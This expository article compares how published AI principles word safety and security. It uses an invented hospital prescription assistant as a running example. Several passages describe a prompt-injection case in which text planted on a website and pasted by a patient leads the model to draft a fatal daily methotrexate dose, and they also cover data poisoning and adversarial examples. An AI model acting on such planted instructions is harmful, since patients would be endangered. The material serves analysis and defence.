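# Safety and security as AI principles: unintended harm and deliberate attack in one commitment

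## AI principles and the two kinds of harm they cover

An AI principle is a short published statement by an organisation or government of what artificial intelligence systems, or the people who build them, ought to do. Principles usually come in sets that cover matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Most sets also promise that AI systems will be safe and secure, often in a single sentence. Safety usually means that a system avoids unintended harm, and security that it withstands deliberate attack, though definitions vary between organisations. By these definitions, a hospital has a safety problem if a programming error causes its computer to mix up two patients' records, and a security problem if an intruder swaps them.

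### Who issues principles, and what force they have

AI principles come from governments, international bodies, companies, research institutions and civil-society groups such as professional associations and campaigning charities. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who mapped these documents for the Council of Europe, classed them as soft law, meaning rules that carry moral or political weight but that no court enforces. They saw apparent agreement that AI should be "ethical", but debate about which requirements, technical standards and working practices would make it so. Similarly, hardly anyone objects to the phrase "safe and secure", but people disagree about what it requires.

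The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows how such a text comes about. The OECD, which has 38 members, mostly wealthy countries, convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Officials turned the group's work into a draft, ministers adopted it in May, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. The text has five principles for everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including organisations that only run one, and five recommendations for governments.

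An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Decision of the OECD Council, which binds every member that did not abstain, or an international agreement, which binds its parties. Countries that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out. A government that ignores the Recommendation on AI may face awkward questions from the other adherents, but a patient harmed by an AI system could not sue anyone for breaching the Recommendation.

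Company principles are even less binding, because the company can change them on its own. Google published a set in 2018 that included limits on AI for weapons and for certain kinds of surveillance. It removed those limits in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Two weeks later, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) sent Google's chief executive a letter protesting the reversal of "a key promise". A public promise can have some legal force, for instance where consumer law forbids a firm to mislead its customers, but a company is mostly free to withdraw a voluntary promise if it does so openly.

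Unlike a principle, a law is passed by a legislature, or issued by a regulator under powers the legislature granted, and people who break it can lose money, a licence or, in serious cases, their liberty. A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on requirements, test methods or terms, usually in enough detail for an inspector to check a product or process against it. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Some standards cover the writing of other standards. For example, *Safety aspects* (2014), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives requirements for people who draft safety clauses. A company policy is a rule that a company sets for its own staff, suppliers or customers. The company may never publish it, but can enforce it by disciplining an employee or closing an account.

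For a system that drafts prescriptions, a principle might be a promise that the system will be safe and secure. A law might require its maker to report serious injuries to a regulator by a fixed deadline. A standard might explain how to estimate the severity and likelihood of each way the system could hurt someone, and a hospital's own policy might forbid staff to connect it to the pharmacy until a named manager signs a form. The principle is the vaguest of the four, and people who write principles tend to know this. The OECD, for example, recommends that governments promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, which suggests that the drafters expected others to supply the detail.

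Government documents can also be non-binding. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a vocabulary of attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They state near the start that their guidance is voluntary and has no legal force.

### A wrong dose by two routes

The medication assistant is an invented hospital AI system that reads patients' messages and drafts repeat prescriptions for a pharmacist to approve. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) covers several similar real systems, which draft replies to messages from cancer patients. Clinicians rated the drafts from one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, well overall, but they found one with medication information that was not in the patient's chart and another that wrongly told a patient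 to fast before a PSA test, a blood test for prostate disease. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, sketch a closer match, a discharge assistant that prepares changes to a patient's medication list and needs a clinician's approval before making them.

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate once a week, on Mondays, and folic acid on the other six days. She is running out of both and writes a hurried message, partly in English and partly in another language, that makes it hard to tell which tablet she takes on which day. The model mixes up the schedules and drafts a prescription for daily methotrexate, which could kill her even though nobody intended any harm.

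Now suppose her own words are clear, but she has pasted in a passage from an arthritis website, and somebody has planted text in that passage to make an AI system change the dose. The draft on the pharmacist's screen is the same as before, daily methotrexate, and a pharmacist who sees only the draft cannot tell which of the two happened.

Researchers have evidence for both routes to harm. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared how clinicians and language models responded to patient cases with altered gender, language style or text format. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes of gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. The study covers choices of treatment, not doses, but a model whose advice shifts with a patient's wording could plausibly mishandle the methotrexate message. For deliberate attacks, *Vulnerability of Large Language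 Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models, and its attacks produced unsafe advice in 94.4% of trials. That figure does not show how many bad drafts a pharmacist would catch.

### Words for what went wrong

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, gives the broader general engineering definition, "potential source of harm". Two hazards in the methotrexate case could lead to harm without anyone intending it. Two tablets with very different schedules are on the same repeat list, and the assistant can draft any dose without a check against the last prescription a doctor approved.

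An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail or serve a harmful end, and who adapts to its defences. Whoever planted the text on the arthritis website may well try again with different text, whereas patients will not change how they write to defeat the hospital's model if it is retrained on messages in two languages.

A threat, as distinct from a hazard, is a possible action by an adversary that would compromise a system, such as planting text that patients are likely to paste into their messages. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit, such as the model's tendency to treat pasted text as an instruction. Official security definitions of both terms are broader. NIST's *Cyber Threat* covers any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system by means such as unauthorised access. Its *threat source* includes situations that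 may accidentally trigger a weakness, so its *vulnerability* covers weaknesses that a threat source could either exploit or trigger. A security engineer who follows these definitions strictly may therefore classify the patient's confusing message as a threat, where a safety engineer would look for a hazard.

Misuse is the use of a system for a purpose its provider did not intend or does not permit, whether or not the user means harm. A patient who asks the medication assistant whether to stop a blood thinner before dental work means no harm but is misusing it, because it exists to draft repeat prescriptions. A man who tries to get it to draft an opioid prescription that no doctor has ordered for him is also misusing it. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it added both intentional and unintentional misuse to the risks that safeguards should address. Vassilev and colleagues use a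 much narrower category, "misuse enablement", for cases where someone gets around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This category might include the man seeking opioids, but it would not include the dental patient.

A guardrail is a trained behaviour or an added filter meant to stop a model from producing harmful outputs or actions. The hospital's supplier might train the model to decline requests for controlled drugs and add a separate program that blocks any draft whose dose differs sharply from the last approved one. The pharmacist guards against the same mistakes, but she is a human check and not a guardrail in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards during training, at deployment and in later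 monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The strategy is meant to protect against malfunction as well as misuse. A filter that compares doses would stop the daily methotrexate whether a malfunction or an attacker had put it in the draft.

### Three ways a trained model can fail

The medication assistant depends on a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Its developers adjusted the model's internal numbers over many rounds of training until its outputs on example data were good enough, rather than writing a rule for each kind of message. This makes the model flexible, but it also means nobody can look up the rule it will apply to a message unlike any of the examples.

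Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe the latter as collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. For example, the assistant might be trained on messages from a city hospital and then used in a rural one, where patients are older and write differently. Or a manufacturer might introduce a new tablet strength. Often nothing visibly breaks, and the model still returns fluent, confident drafts, but they are wrong more often than the developers would expect from their tests.

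An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The best-known cases involve images. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems classified as speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom high-security systems misidentified. The alteration can be so slight that a person would miss it or think it unimportant. Goh and colleagues point out that the same principle applies to text. An adversarial example resembles distribution shift in that the model meets an input unlike those it learned from, but here someone has looked for an input that would make it fail.

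In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the material a language model has to process, and the model may act on them as if they came from its operator. This can happen because the model usually receives the operator's instructions and the material as one run of text. The medication assistant, for example, receives the hospital's instructions followed by the patient's message and anything she has pasted into it. The model can read the planted instructions correctly and still give them an authority they should not have. Goh and colleagues note that in a hospital such text could also arrive in imported clinical notes or outside documents, which neither the patient nor the pharmacist wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, attack success rates have declined over time as developers trained models to resist, so the 94.4% that Lee and colleagues measured may not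 hold for newer models.

Harm can originate in a model's training data, before any patient uses the model. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to generate harmful medical content. An attacker could plant such text deliberately, but Goh and colleagues add that ordinary inaccurate or outdated material from the internet can also bias a model's output.

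Specialists often study only one of the two kinds of harm. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without any attacker, but they leave those flaws out of their scope. A hospital that worked through their entire taxonomy would have closely examined the planted text but not the hurried message in two languages.

A hospital that buys the medication assistant will probably find, in its supplier's principles or its government's, a promise that AI systems should be safe and secure. How well that promise protects the woman on methotrexate depends on three questions. What do the published principles state when read closely and compared? Should one principle cover both the misread message and the planted text, or does each need its own? What must engineers do to keep the promise, both before the assistant drafts its first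 prescription and while it is in use?

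## How published principles word the commitment

In January 2020, Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 36 sets of AI principles. All of the sets date from before 2020, so the study shows how the first wave of drafters wrote. The team chose prominent documents from governments, international bodies, companies and civil-society groups. They included general statements about how people ought to develop and use AI, and excluded guidance for a single industry or on a single topic. They read each document for 47 principles, which they grouped into eight themes, including "Safety and Security".

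A document counted towards that theme if the team found any of four principles in it: safety, security, security by design or predictability. Security by design means that engineers build protections in from the start, and predictability means that a system's outputs are consistent with its inputs. The theme came up in 81% of the documents, safety in 61%, security in 67%, predictability in 11% and security by design in 8%. In whole documents, that is 29, 22, 24, four and three of the 36. (Fjeld and colleagues also write that the theme appears in about three-quarters of the documents, which would be 27 and not 29.)

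If 22 documents included safety, 24 included security and no more than 29 included either, then between 17 and 22 included both. So roughly half of the drafters, perhaps a few more, promised both, and at least two promised security without safety. Only three asked engineers to build security in from the start.

Fjeld and colleagues describe safety as the proper internal functioning of a system and the avoidance of unintended harm, and security as protection against external threats. They found that drafters often mention the two together, and they suggest that the word "reliability" connects them. On their account, a reliable system is safe because it performs as intended, and secure because unauthorised outsiders cannot compromise it. But "reliability" covers security only if the drafter has already decided that it includes resistance to attack. Engineers usually rate reliability under stated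 conditions, and somebody who plants text on an arthritis website changes those conditions. The medication assistant could draft correct prescriptions from ten thousand honest messages, which most people would call reliable, and still follow the first planted instruction it reads.

A count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed commitment. Clarke compiled 22 documents on AI and scored each by how many of 50 principles it reflects at least modestly, a similarly low threshold. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI ethics*, write that the contents of AI ethics charters "vary wildly", from short, vague position statements to transcripts of democratic debates. Two documents can each score for both safety and security and still commit their issuers to quite different things. Much depends on how the drafters joined the two words. Some covered both in one sentence,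 some named two risks under one heading, some treated one as part of the other, and some gave each its own heading.

### One sentence for accidents and attacks

The OECD covers both kinds of harm in a single sentence. Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or "other adverse conditions".

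The OECD principle lists conditions rather than causes, which is useful because nobody has to establish what happened before the commitment applies. The woman on methotrexate who writes a muddled message is using the assistant normally, and planted text in a passage she pastes in probably counts as an adverse condition. The assistant should function appropriately in both cases. The weak point is the word "unreasonable", which allows some risk. The principle gives no way to measure that risk and leaves open whether a hospital may tolerate as much risk from attacks as from errors.

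One change in the 2024 revision was to add security to the risks that the sentence rules out. The 2019 version already asked for secure systems and mentioned misuse, but it ruled out only unreasonable safety risk, so it treated security as a way to avoid endangering people. The current version covers "safety and/or security risks", which now clearly includes a breach that exposes patients' messages without injuring anybody.

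The revision also added a paragraph saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The OECD presents this as an answer to safety concerns, but it would be just as useful during an attack. A hospital that finds daily methotrexate in the assistant's drafts can switch the assistant off before working out whether a bad update or an attacker caused the error.

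The OECD put the new wording on misuse in principle 1.2, on the rule of law and human rights, which now also covers uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also moved the duties of traceability and risk management from 1.4, the safety and security principle, to 1.5, on accountability. Traceability means keeping track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, and AI actors should apply risk management to every phase of a system's life. An engineer who reads only 1.4 will therefore learn that a system needs an off switch, but not that somebody should look for hazards before it goes live. This is a practical reason to follow the OECD's advice to consider the principles as a whole.

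Other governments have borrowed the OECD's wording. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* lists international principles, and gives the same heading, "Robustness, security and safety", for both Brazil's national AI strategy and the OECD.

A sentence can also cover both accidental and deliberate harm but describe a different danger. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). This harm stems from the capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Deliberate harm here means people using a model against others, whereas an insecure system in the OECD's sense is mainly one that somebody can turn against its own users or operators. For example, a criminal who asks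 a model for malicious code may not have attacked the model.

### Two risks under one heading

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under the shared heading "Safety and security", it defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack. UNESCO wants people to avoid, address, prevent and eliminate both throughout a system's life. A hospital that adopted this wording would have to answer for both the misread message and the planted text.

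"Eliminate" is a much stronger verb than anything in the OECD's principle. Taken literally, it is a promise nobody can keep for a trained model, because nobody can list in advance everything the model will get wrong. The OECD's word "unreasonable" is vague, but it sets a standard that a hospital could at least try to meet.

UNESCO also proposes a way to make AI safe and secure, which is to share data in ways that protect privacy so that developers can train and validate their models on good-quality data. This suits accidents much better than attacks. More messages from bilingual patients might well have helped the assistant read the hurried one, but they would do little against someone who posts a new instruction every week.

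The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, includes a principle called "Safety, security and robustness". The principle is a single sentence much like the OECD's, with a request that people continually identify, assess and manage risks. The explanation below it treats safety and security separately. On safety, ministers asked every regulator to assess how likely AI is to endanger people in its sector, since the risks are obvious in health care but can appear in many other sectors. On security, they asked developers to know which threats apply at each stage of a system's life and to build in resilience to them. They suggested that regulators consult the National Cyber Security Centre's principles for machine learning, and said some regulators might require regular testing.

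The white paper addresses regulators directly and engineers only through them. A medicines regulator could find much to use in the safety half of the commitment, and a regulator of financial advice rather less. The maker of the medication assistant would have to wait to see what its own regulator asked for.

### One word inside the other

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles. Under the sixth, headed "Safety", AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where ...". No principle is headed "Security".

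The Asilomar principles also include attack, in a principle on research funding. It lists the question of how to make systems robust enough to do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked", according to the text of a California resolution on LegiScan. The question covers both accidents and attacks, but it is addressed to researchers and is not a commitment to the public.

Smart Dubai, the office that then ran the emirate's digital services, put safety under the heading "Security" in its 2019 principles. It asks there for AI systems that are safe, secure and controllable by humans, and makes the safety of operators, users and other people a paramount concern in design. It also wants designated people to be able to override a system that significantly affects someone's life, or to reverse its decisions. Most drafters would have called that safety. Smart Dubai also asks for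 systems that are verifiably secure throughout their operational lifetime, wording so close to Asilomar's "Safety" principle that it may well have been borrowed from it. A reader who searched both documents for a "security" heading would find Smart Dubai's commitment and miss Asilomar's, although they ask for much the same thing.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI went into far more detail in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. Its second requirement, "Technical robustness and safety", has four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The group explains that attackers may target a system's data, its model, or the underlying software and hardware. It adds that to call a system secure, developers must also consider unintended applications and abuse by malicious people,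 which brings misuse under the same requirement.

Under the group's idea of a fallback plan, a system might switch from its statistical model to a procedure with fixed rules when something goes wrong, or ask a human operator before it continues. The medication assistant could copy the last dose a doctor approved whenever a message seems to ask for a different one, and ask the pharmacist about the change. This would stop the daily methotrexate by either route, provided the assistant noticed the discrepancy.

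### Separate headings

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society organisations, launched its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels in October 2018. Two of the twelve guidelines address safety and security separately. The "Public Safety Obligation" requires institutions to assess the public safety risks of AI systems that "direct or control physical devices" and put safety controls in place. The "Cybersecurity Obligation", a single short sentence, requires institutions to secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats. Another guideline requires an institution to terminate a system once human control of it is no longer possible.

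The public safety guideline refers to physical devices, so on a plain reading it does not apply to the hospital's medication assistant, which drafts text for a pharmacist and controls no device. The cybersecurity guideline does apply. Separate guidelines can differ in scope, and these two cover the planted text but not the misread message, even though both put the same fatal dose on the screen. For the misread message, a patient's lawyer would have to rely on another guideline, on the accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions.

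NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, is voluntary guidance and not strictly a set of principles, but its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI read much like one. One of the seven is "safe", which means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST mentions several practical approaches to safety, including simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from what its makers expected.

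Under another characteristic, "secure and resilient", NIST mentions adversarial examples, poisoned training data and stolen models, so its description of attacks is about as specific as the European group's. But NIST uses "resilience" to mean the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, and those need no attacker. If a manufacturer brought out a new tablet strength and the assistant's drafts went wrong as a result, "resilient" would cover the problem. NIST's text therefore separates unintended harm from deliberate attack less clearly than its headings do.

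Microsoft splits safety and security between two of its six principles, "Reliability and safety" and "Privacy and security". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's list of the principles in New Zealand's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* has a similar heading, "Reliability, security and privacy", but none that mentions safety. Placing security next to privacy suggests the protection of data, as when an intruder copies patients' messages. But an attacker who plants text that alters a dose may not copy any data. Microsoft's guidance for developers covers this kind of attack alongside accidents, under "Reliability and safety", where it calls for systems to "resist harmful manipulation".

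### Google in 2018 and in 2025

The third of Google's seven principles of 2018, "Be built and tested for safety", promised "strong safety and security practices to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm". As at Asilomar, security is part of safety, but here it also has a stated purpose, which is to prevent unintended results. The sentence doesn't specify whose intentions count. The person who planted the text intended the daily methotrexate, though neither Google nor the hospital wanted it. On a charitable reading, Google's own intentions count and the sentence covers attacks, but a stricter reading is that it covers accidents and mentions security in passing.

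Google named some engineering measures, saying that in suitable cases it would test AI technologies in constrained environments and monitor them after deployment. It addressed misuse separately, in a promise to limit harmful or abusive applications and in a list of uses it would not pursue. It dropped that list in February 2025.

That revision replaced the seven principles with three: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Safety no longer has its own heading. Under the second principle, Google says that it invests in safety and security research and benchmarks, and separately that it promotes "privacy and security". It also promises design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to reduce "unintended or harmful outcomes". The word "or" resolves the earlier ambiguity, because a harmful outcome counts even if somebody intended it. The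 later wording is therefore broader, at least on attacks, although most of the attention went to the limits that Google removed.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest of these documents came out on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had met AI executives in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that they included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text is voluntary, five pages long and has no list of signatories. Anyone who wants to hold a particular company to it will therefore first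 have to show that the company agreed.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, one of which is "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". None of them names security. This heading pairs safety with honesty and transparency, whereas most of the older texts pair it with security. No heading clearly covers the planted text unless a reader takes "safe by design" to include resistance to attack, as the people at Asilomar did with "safety".

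The detailed text does mention attacks, but with AI as the weapon. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays a passage, cited by the *Guardian*, in which the drafters write that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (systems that copy themselves without human help) and attacks against critical systems will require international agreement. They add that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. This is closer to the Bletchley warning than to the OECD's "secure". On accidents, Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reports that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

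The provisions most relevant to a hospital are about human control. Faisal reports that decisions to deny someone care must stay with a human. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential health decisions. These provisions would help a patient whose prescription the assistant wrongly refused to draft, but they would do little for the woman on methotrexate. A pharmacist already stands between her and the assistant, and the danger is that the pharmacist will approve the draft.

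Таралеж's Bulgarian report *Крал Чарлз III подкрепи десет принципа за безопасно развитие на изкуствения интелект* lists strict safety tests before deployment among the main proposals. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave a longer list of engineering requirements when he welcomed the principles (IT-Online, 2026). He wants engineers to test, verify and monitor systems as they evolve, to be clear about who is accountable at each stage up to decommissioning, and to be equipped to intervene. This is his own account of what the principles demand, and he says putting them into practice is a job for engineers.

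### The wordings compared

Most of the engineering measures in these documents, such as testing, monitoring and human override, would be familiar to a safety engineer. Some would also stop an attack, since a pharmacist can reject a bad draft whoever caused it. Ordinary testing is less dependable against attacks, because testers tend to use the messages a hospital expects to receive and an attacker will send something else. Only the European group and NIST name particular kinds of attack on an AI system. None of the wording above includes numbers, such as how rare a wrong dose must be or how quickly a supplier must fix a vulnerability, so a hospital has to look for them in laws, standards and contracts.

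In the table, "attacks" means attacks on the AI system itself. "Not named" applies only to the principle in that row, and the same document may cover the topic elsewhere.

| Document | Heading | Accidents | Attacks | Misuse | Engineering measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 revision | Robustness, security and safety | No unreasonable safety risk in normal or adverse conditions | No unreasonable security risk in the same conditions | Foreseeable misuse; further safeguards in principle 1.2 | Override, repair, safe decommissioning |
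| UNESCO, 2021 | Safety and security | "Unwanted harms" | "Vulnerabilities to attack" | Not named | Training and validation on good data |
| UK white paper, 2023 | Safety, security and robustness | Regulators assess the risk in each sector | Developers build in resilience to threats | Not named | Regular testing, if a regulator requires it |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Safety | "Safe" | "Secure" | Not named | Verification, where feasible |
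| Smart Dubai, 2019 | Security | People's safety is paramount | Verifiably secure systems | Tight control of lethal autonomous weapons | Human override, reversal of decisions |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Minimise unintentional and unexpected harm | Attacks on data, model and infrastructure | Unintended applications, malicious abuse | Fallback to fixed rules or to a human |
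| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | Public Safety Obligation; Cybersecurity Obligation | Public safety risks, for systems that control physical devices | Cybersecurity threats | Not named | Risk assessment, unspecified safety controls |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Safe; Secure and resilient | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, theft of models | Misuse of the model or data, under resilience | Simulation, testing, monitoring, shutdown |
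| Microsoft | Reliability and safety; Privacy and security | Safe response to unanticipated conditions | "Secure" systems; resistance to manipulation comes under safety | Not named | Verification under actual operating conditions |
| Google, 2018 | Be built and tested for safety | "Unintended results" | Security practices, with no attack described | Separate promise to limit abusive applications | Constrained tests, monitoring |
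| Google, 2025 | Responsible development and deployment | "Unintended or harmful outcomes" | Security research; "privacy and security" | Not named | Design, testing, monitoring, safeguards |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | Unintended consequences, up to existential risks | No heading names security | Limits on biological weapons and on attacks against critical systems | Safety tests before deployment |

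## Two ways to tell safety from security

Fjeld and colleagues tie safety to unintended harm and security to external threats. "Unintended" refers to intent, while "external" refers to where the danger comes from. Many definitions mix these two criteria. Under the intent test, harm is a security problem if someone meant it and a safety problem if no one did. Under the direction test, a system has a safety problem if it harms the people or things around it, and a security problem if something around it harms the system. The two tests often produce the same result, so they are easy to mistake for one.

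### The intent test

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue for the intent test in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. By their definition, a safe AI system avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, environments and institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability "to remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system keeps its information confidential, prevents unauthorised changes and stays available when people need it.

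Their main argument is that accidents and attacks call for different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message, m, over a noisy line that may corrupt it. She uses a public formula called CRC to compute a short number, the checksum S = CRC(m), and sends S with the message. Bob receives a message m′, which may differ from m. He computes CRC(m′) and compares the result with S. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob can ask Alice to send it again.

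Now suppose Eve wants to deceive Bob. She replaces Alice's message with her own, computes the new message's checksum and sends both. Bob's check passes because anyone can use the formula. Alice can prevent this with a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a key that only she and Bob have. Eve does not know k, so she cannot produce a code that matches her message.

The hospital could use either tool when the medication assistant sends a draft to the pharmacy's computer. A checksum would detect it if a faulty cable garbled the word "weekly", but not if an intruder changed the word to "daily" and recomputed the checksum. An authentication code would detect both. This slightly weakens the analogy, because the security tool also does the safety job, though it requires the hospital to keep a key secret. Neither tool would have stopped the daily methotrexate, whether it came from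 the misread message or the planted text, because the model wrote the wrong dose before any code was computed, and a valid code proves only that the draft arrived as the model wrote it.

Engineers and governments have long divided their work by whether harm is intended. *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (Paul, 2015) says that safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, until attacks such as 9/11 and Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, forced a change. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) notes that negotiators have handled nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, separately from nuclear security, which concerns malicious people. It describes the same division in American research funding. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research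 on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded defences against attacks on AI. The first programme could therefore have funded work to protect the medication assistant from the misread message, but not from the planted text.

### The direction test

The blog article *Safety Versus Security* repeats a concise version of the direction test, in which safety means "the system must not harm the world" and security means "the world must not harm the system". The computer scientists Burns, McDermid and Dobson drew a similar distinction in 1992.

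Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines both terms more fully. Safety means stopping a system from harming its surroundings or affecting them in unwanted ways, usually to protect people's lives, nature or assets. Security means preventing "often-adversarial environmental agents or conditions" from harming the system or affecting it in unwanted ways. The words "often" and "conditions" allow for a security problem without an adversary, such as a power surge that corrupts the assistant's stored data.

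Qi and colleagues treat direction and intent as separate dimensions. Direction describes what people want to protect, and intent describes the threats they plan for. But they define security's direction as protecting the system against "malicious external actors", which makes it depend on intent too. Under that wording, the power surge is not a security failure, because nobody was malicious, and it is not a safety failure unless it hurts someone outside the system. The definitions from Lin and colleagues have the same gap. They define safety in terms of harm to people, environments and institutions, and security in terms of deliberate attacks, so accidental damage confined to the system falls under neither. If a hospital copied either pair of definitions into a contract, the contract might not require anyone to protect its records from a power surge.

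### Where the tests disagree

The table crosses the two tests, with an example from the medication assistant in each cell.

| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody meant it** | The assistant misreads a hurried message and drafts daily methotrexate. Both tests: safety. | A technician's faulty update scrambles the file of last approved doses. Intent test: safety. Direction test: security. |
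| **Somebody meant it** | Planted text makes the assistant draft daily methotrexate. Intent test: security. Direction test: safety. | An intruder steals a copy of the model. Both tests: security. |

The planted text is the more dangerous of the two cases on which the tests disagree. The intent test classes it as a security problem from start to finish. The direction test classes it as a safety problem because a patient gets hurt, though it began with outside interference in the system. Qi and colleagues describe such cases as a causal chain in which an adversary causes a security failure and the resulting harm is a matter for safety. This is sensible, but a hospital still has to decide who investigates. A security team would ask how the text reached the model and who wrote it. A safety team would ask why the assistant could draft a daily dose of a weekly drug at all. The hospital needs both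 answers and will probably get only one if it sends the incident to only one team.

In Khlaaf's account, a threat can count as a type of hazard, so engineers can do security analysis as part of a larger safety assessment. They would start from the harm, a fatal dose, and work back to everything that could cause it, including the muddled message and the planted text.

The disagreement about accidents inside the system is less dramatic, but hospitals probably meet it more often. Suppose a technician accidentally copies the archive of patients' messages into a public folder. The intent test makes this a safety problem because nobody meant to do it. Most hospitals would still call their security staff, since the messages are no longer confidential, just as if an intruder had taken them, and some of the same access controls would have prevented both. The direction test gives the more natural answer,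 security, because the archive belongs to the system. But that answer isn't entirely clear-cut, because the people hurt by the leak are patients, such as a man whose employer learns about his illness.

The answer can also change over time. If the technician's update scrambles the file of approved doses on Monday night, the damage is at first confined to the system. Once the assistant uses the file to draft a prescription on Tuesday morning, the same fault can injure a patient.

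The intent test helps predict whether a danger will adapt, since an attacker, unlike a faulty update, will. The direction test helps decide what needs protecting. An engineer needs to know both, but can learn at most one from the label "safety" or "security", and only if its author has said which test it rests on.

### Misuse and broken guardrails

Misuse is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues divide it by intent. If a language model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it, they class that as misuse in the safety sense. If an attacker uses prompt injection to get malicious code out of a model, they class that as misuse in the security sense. The case of the patient who asks about her blood thinner before dental work would therefore come under safety.

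Suppose a man asks the assistant, without any trick, how many of his mother's heart tablets would kill her, and the assistant tells him. He means harm, so the intent test seems to make this a security problem. Yet he has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, as the definition of security from Lin and colleagues requires. Their summary of the risks from chatbots puts the prevention of intentional misuse under security and the avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so the assistant's answer belongs under both. The direction test handles the case better. It makes this a safety problem, whatever the man intended, because the assistant's output endangers someone outside the system.

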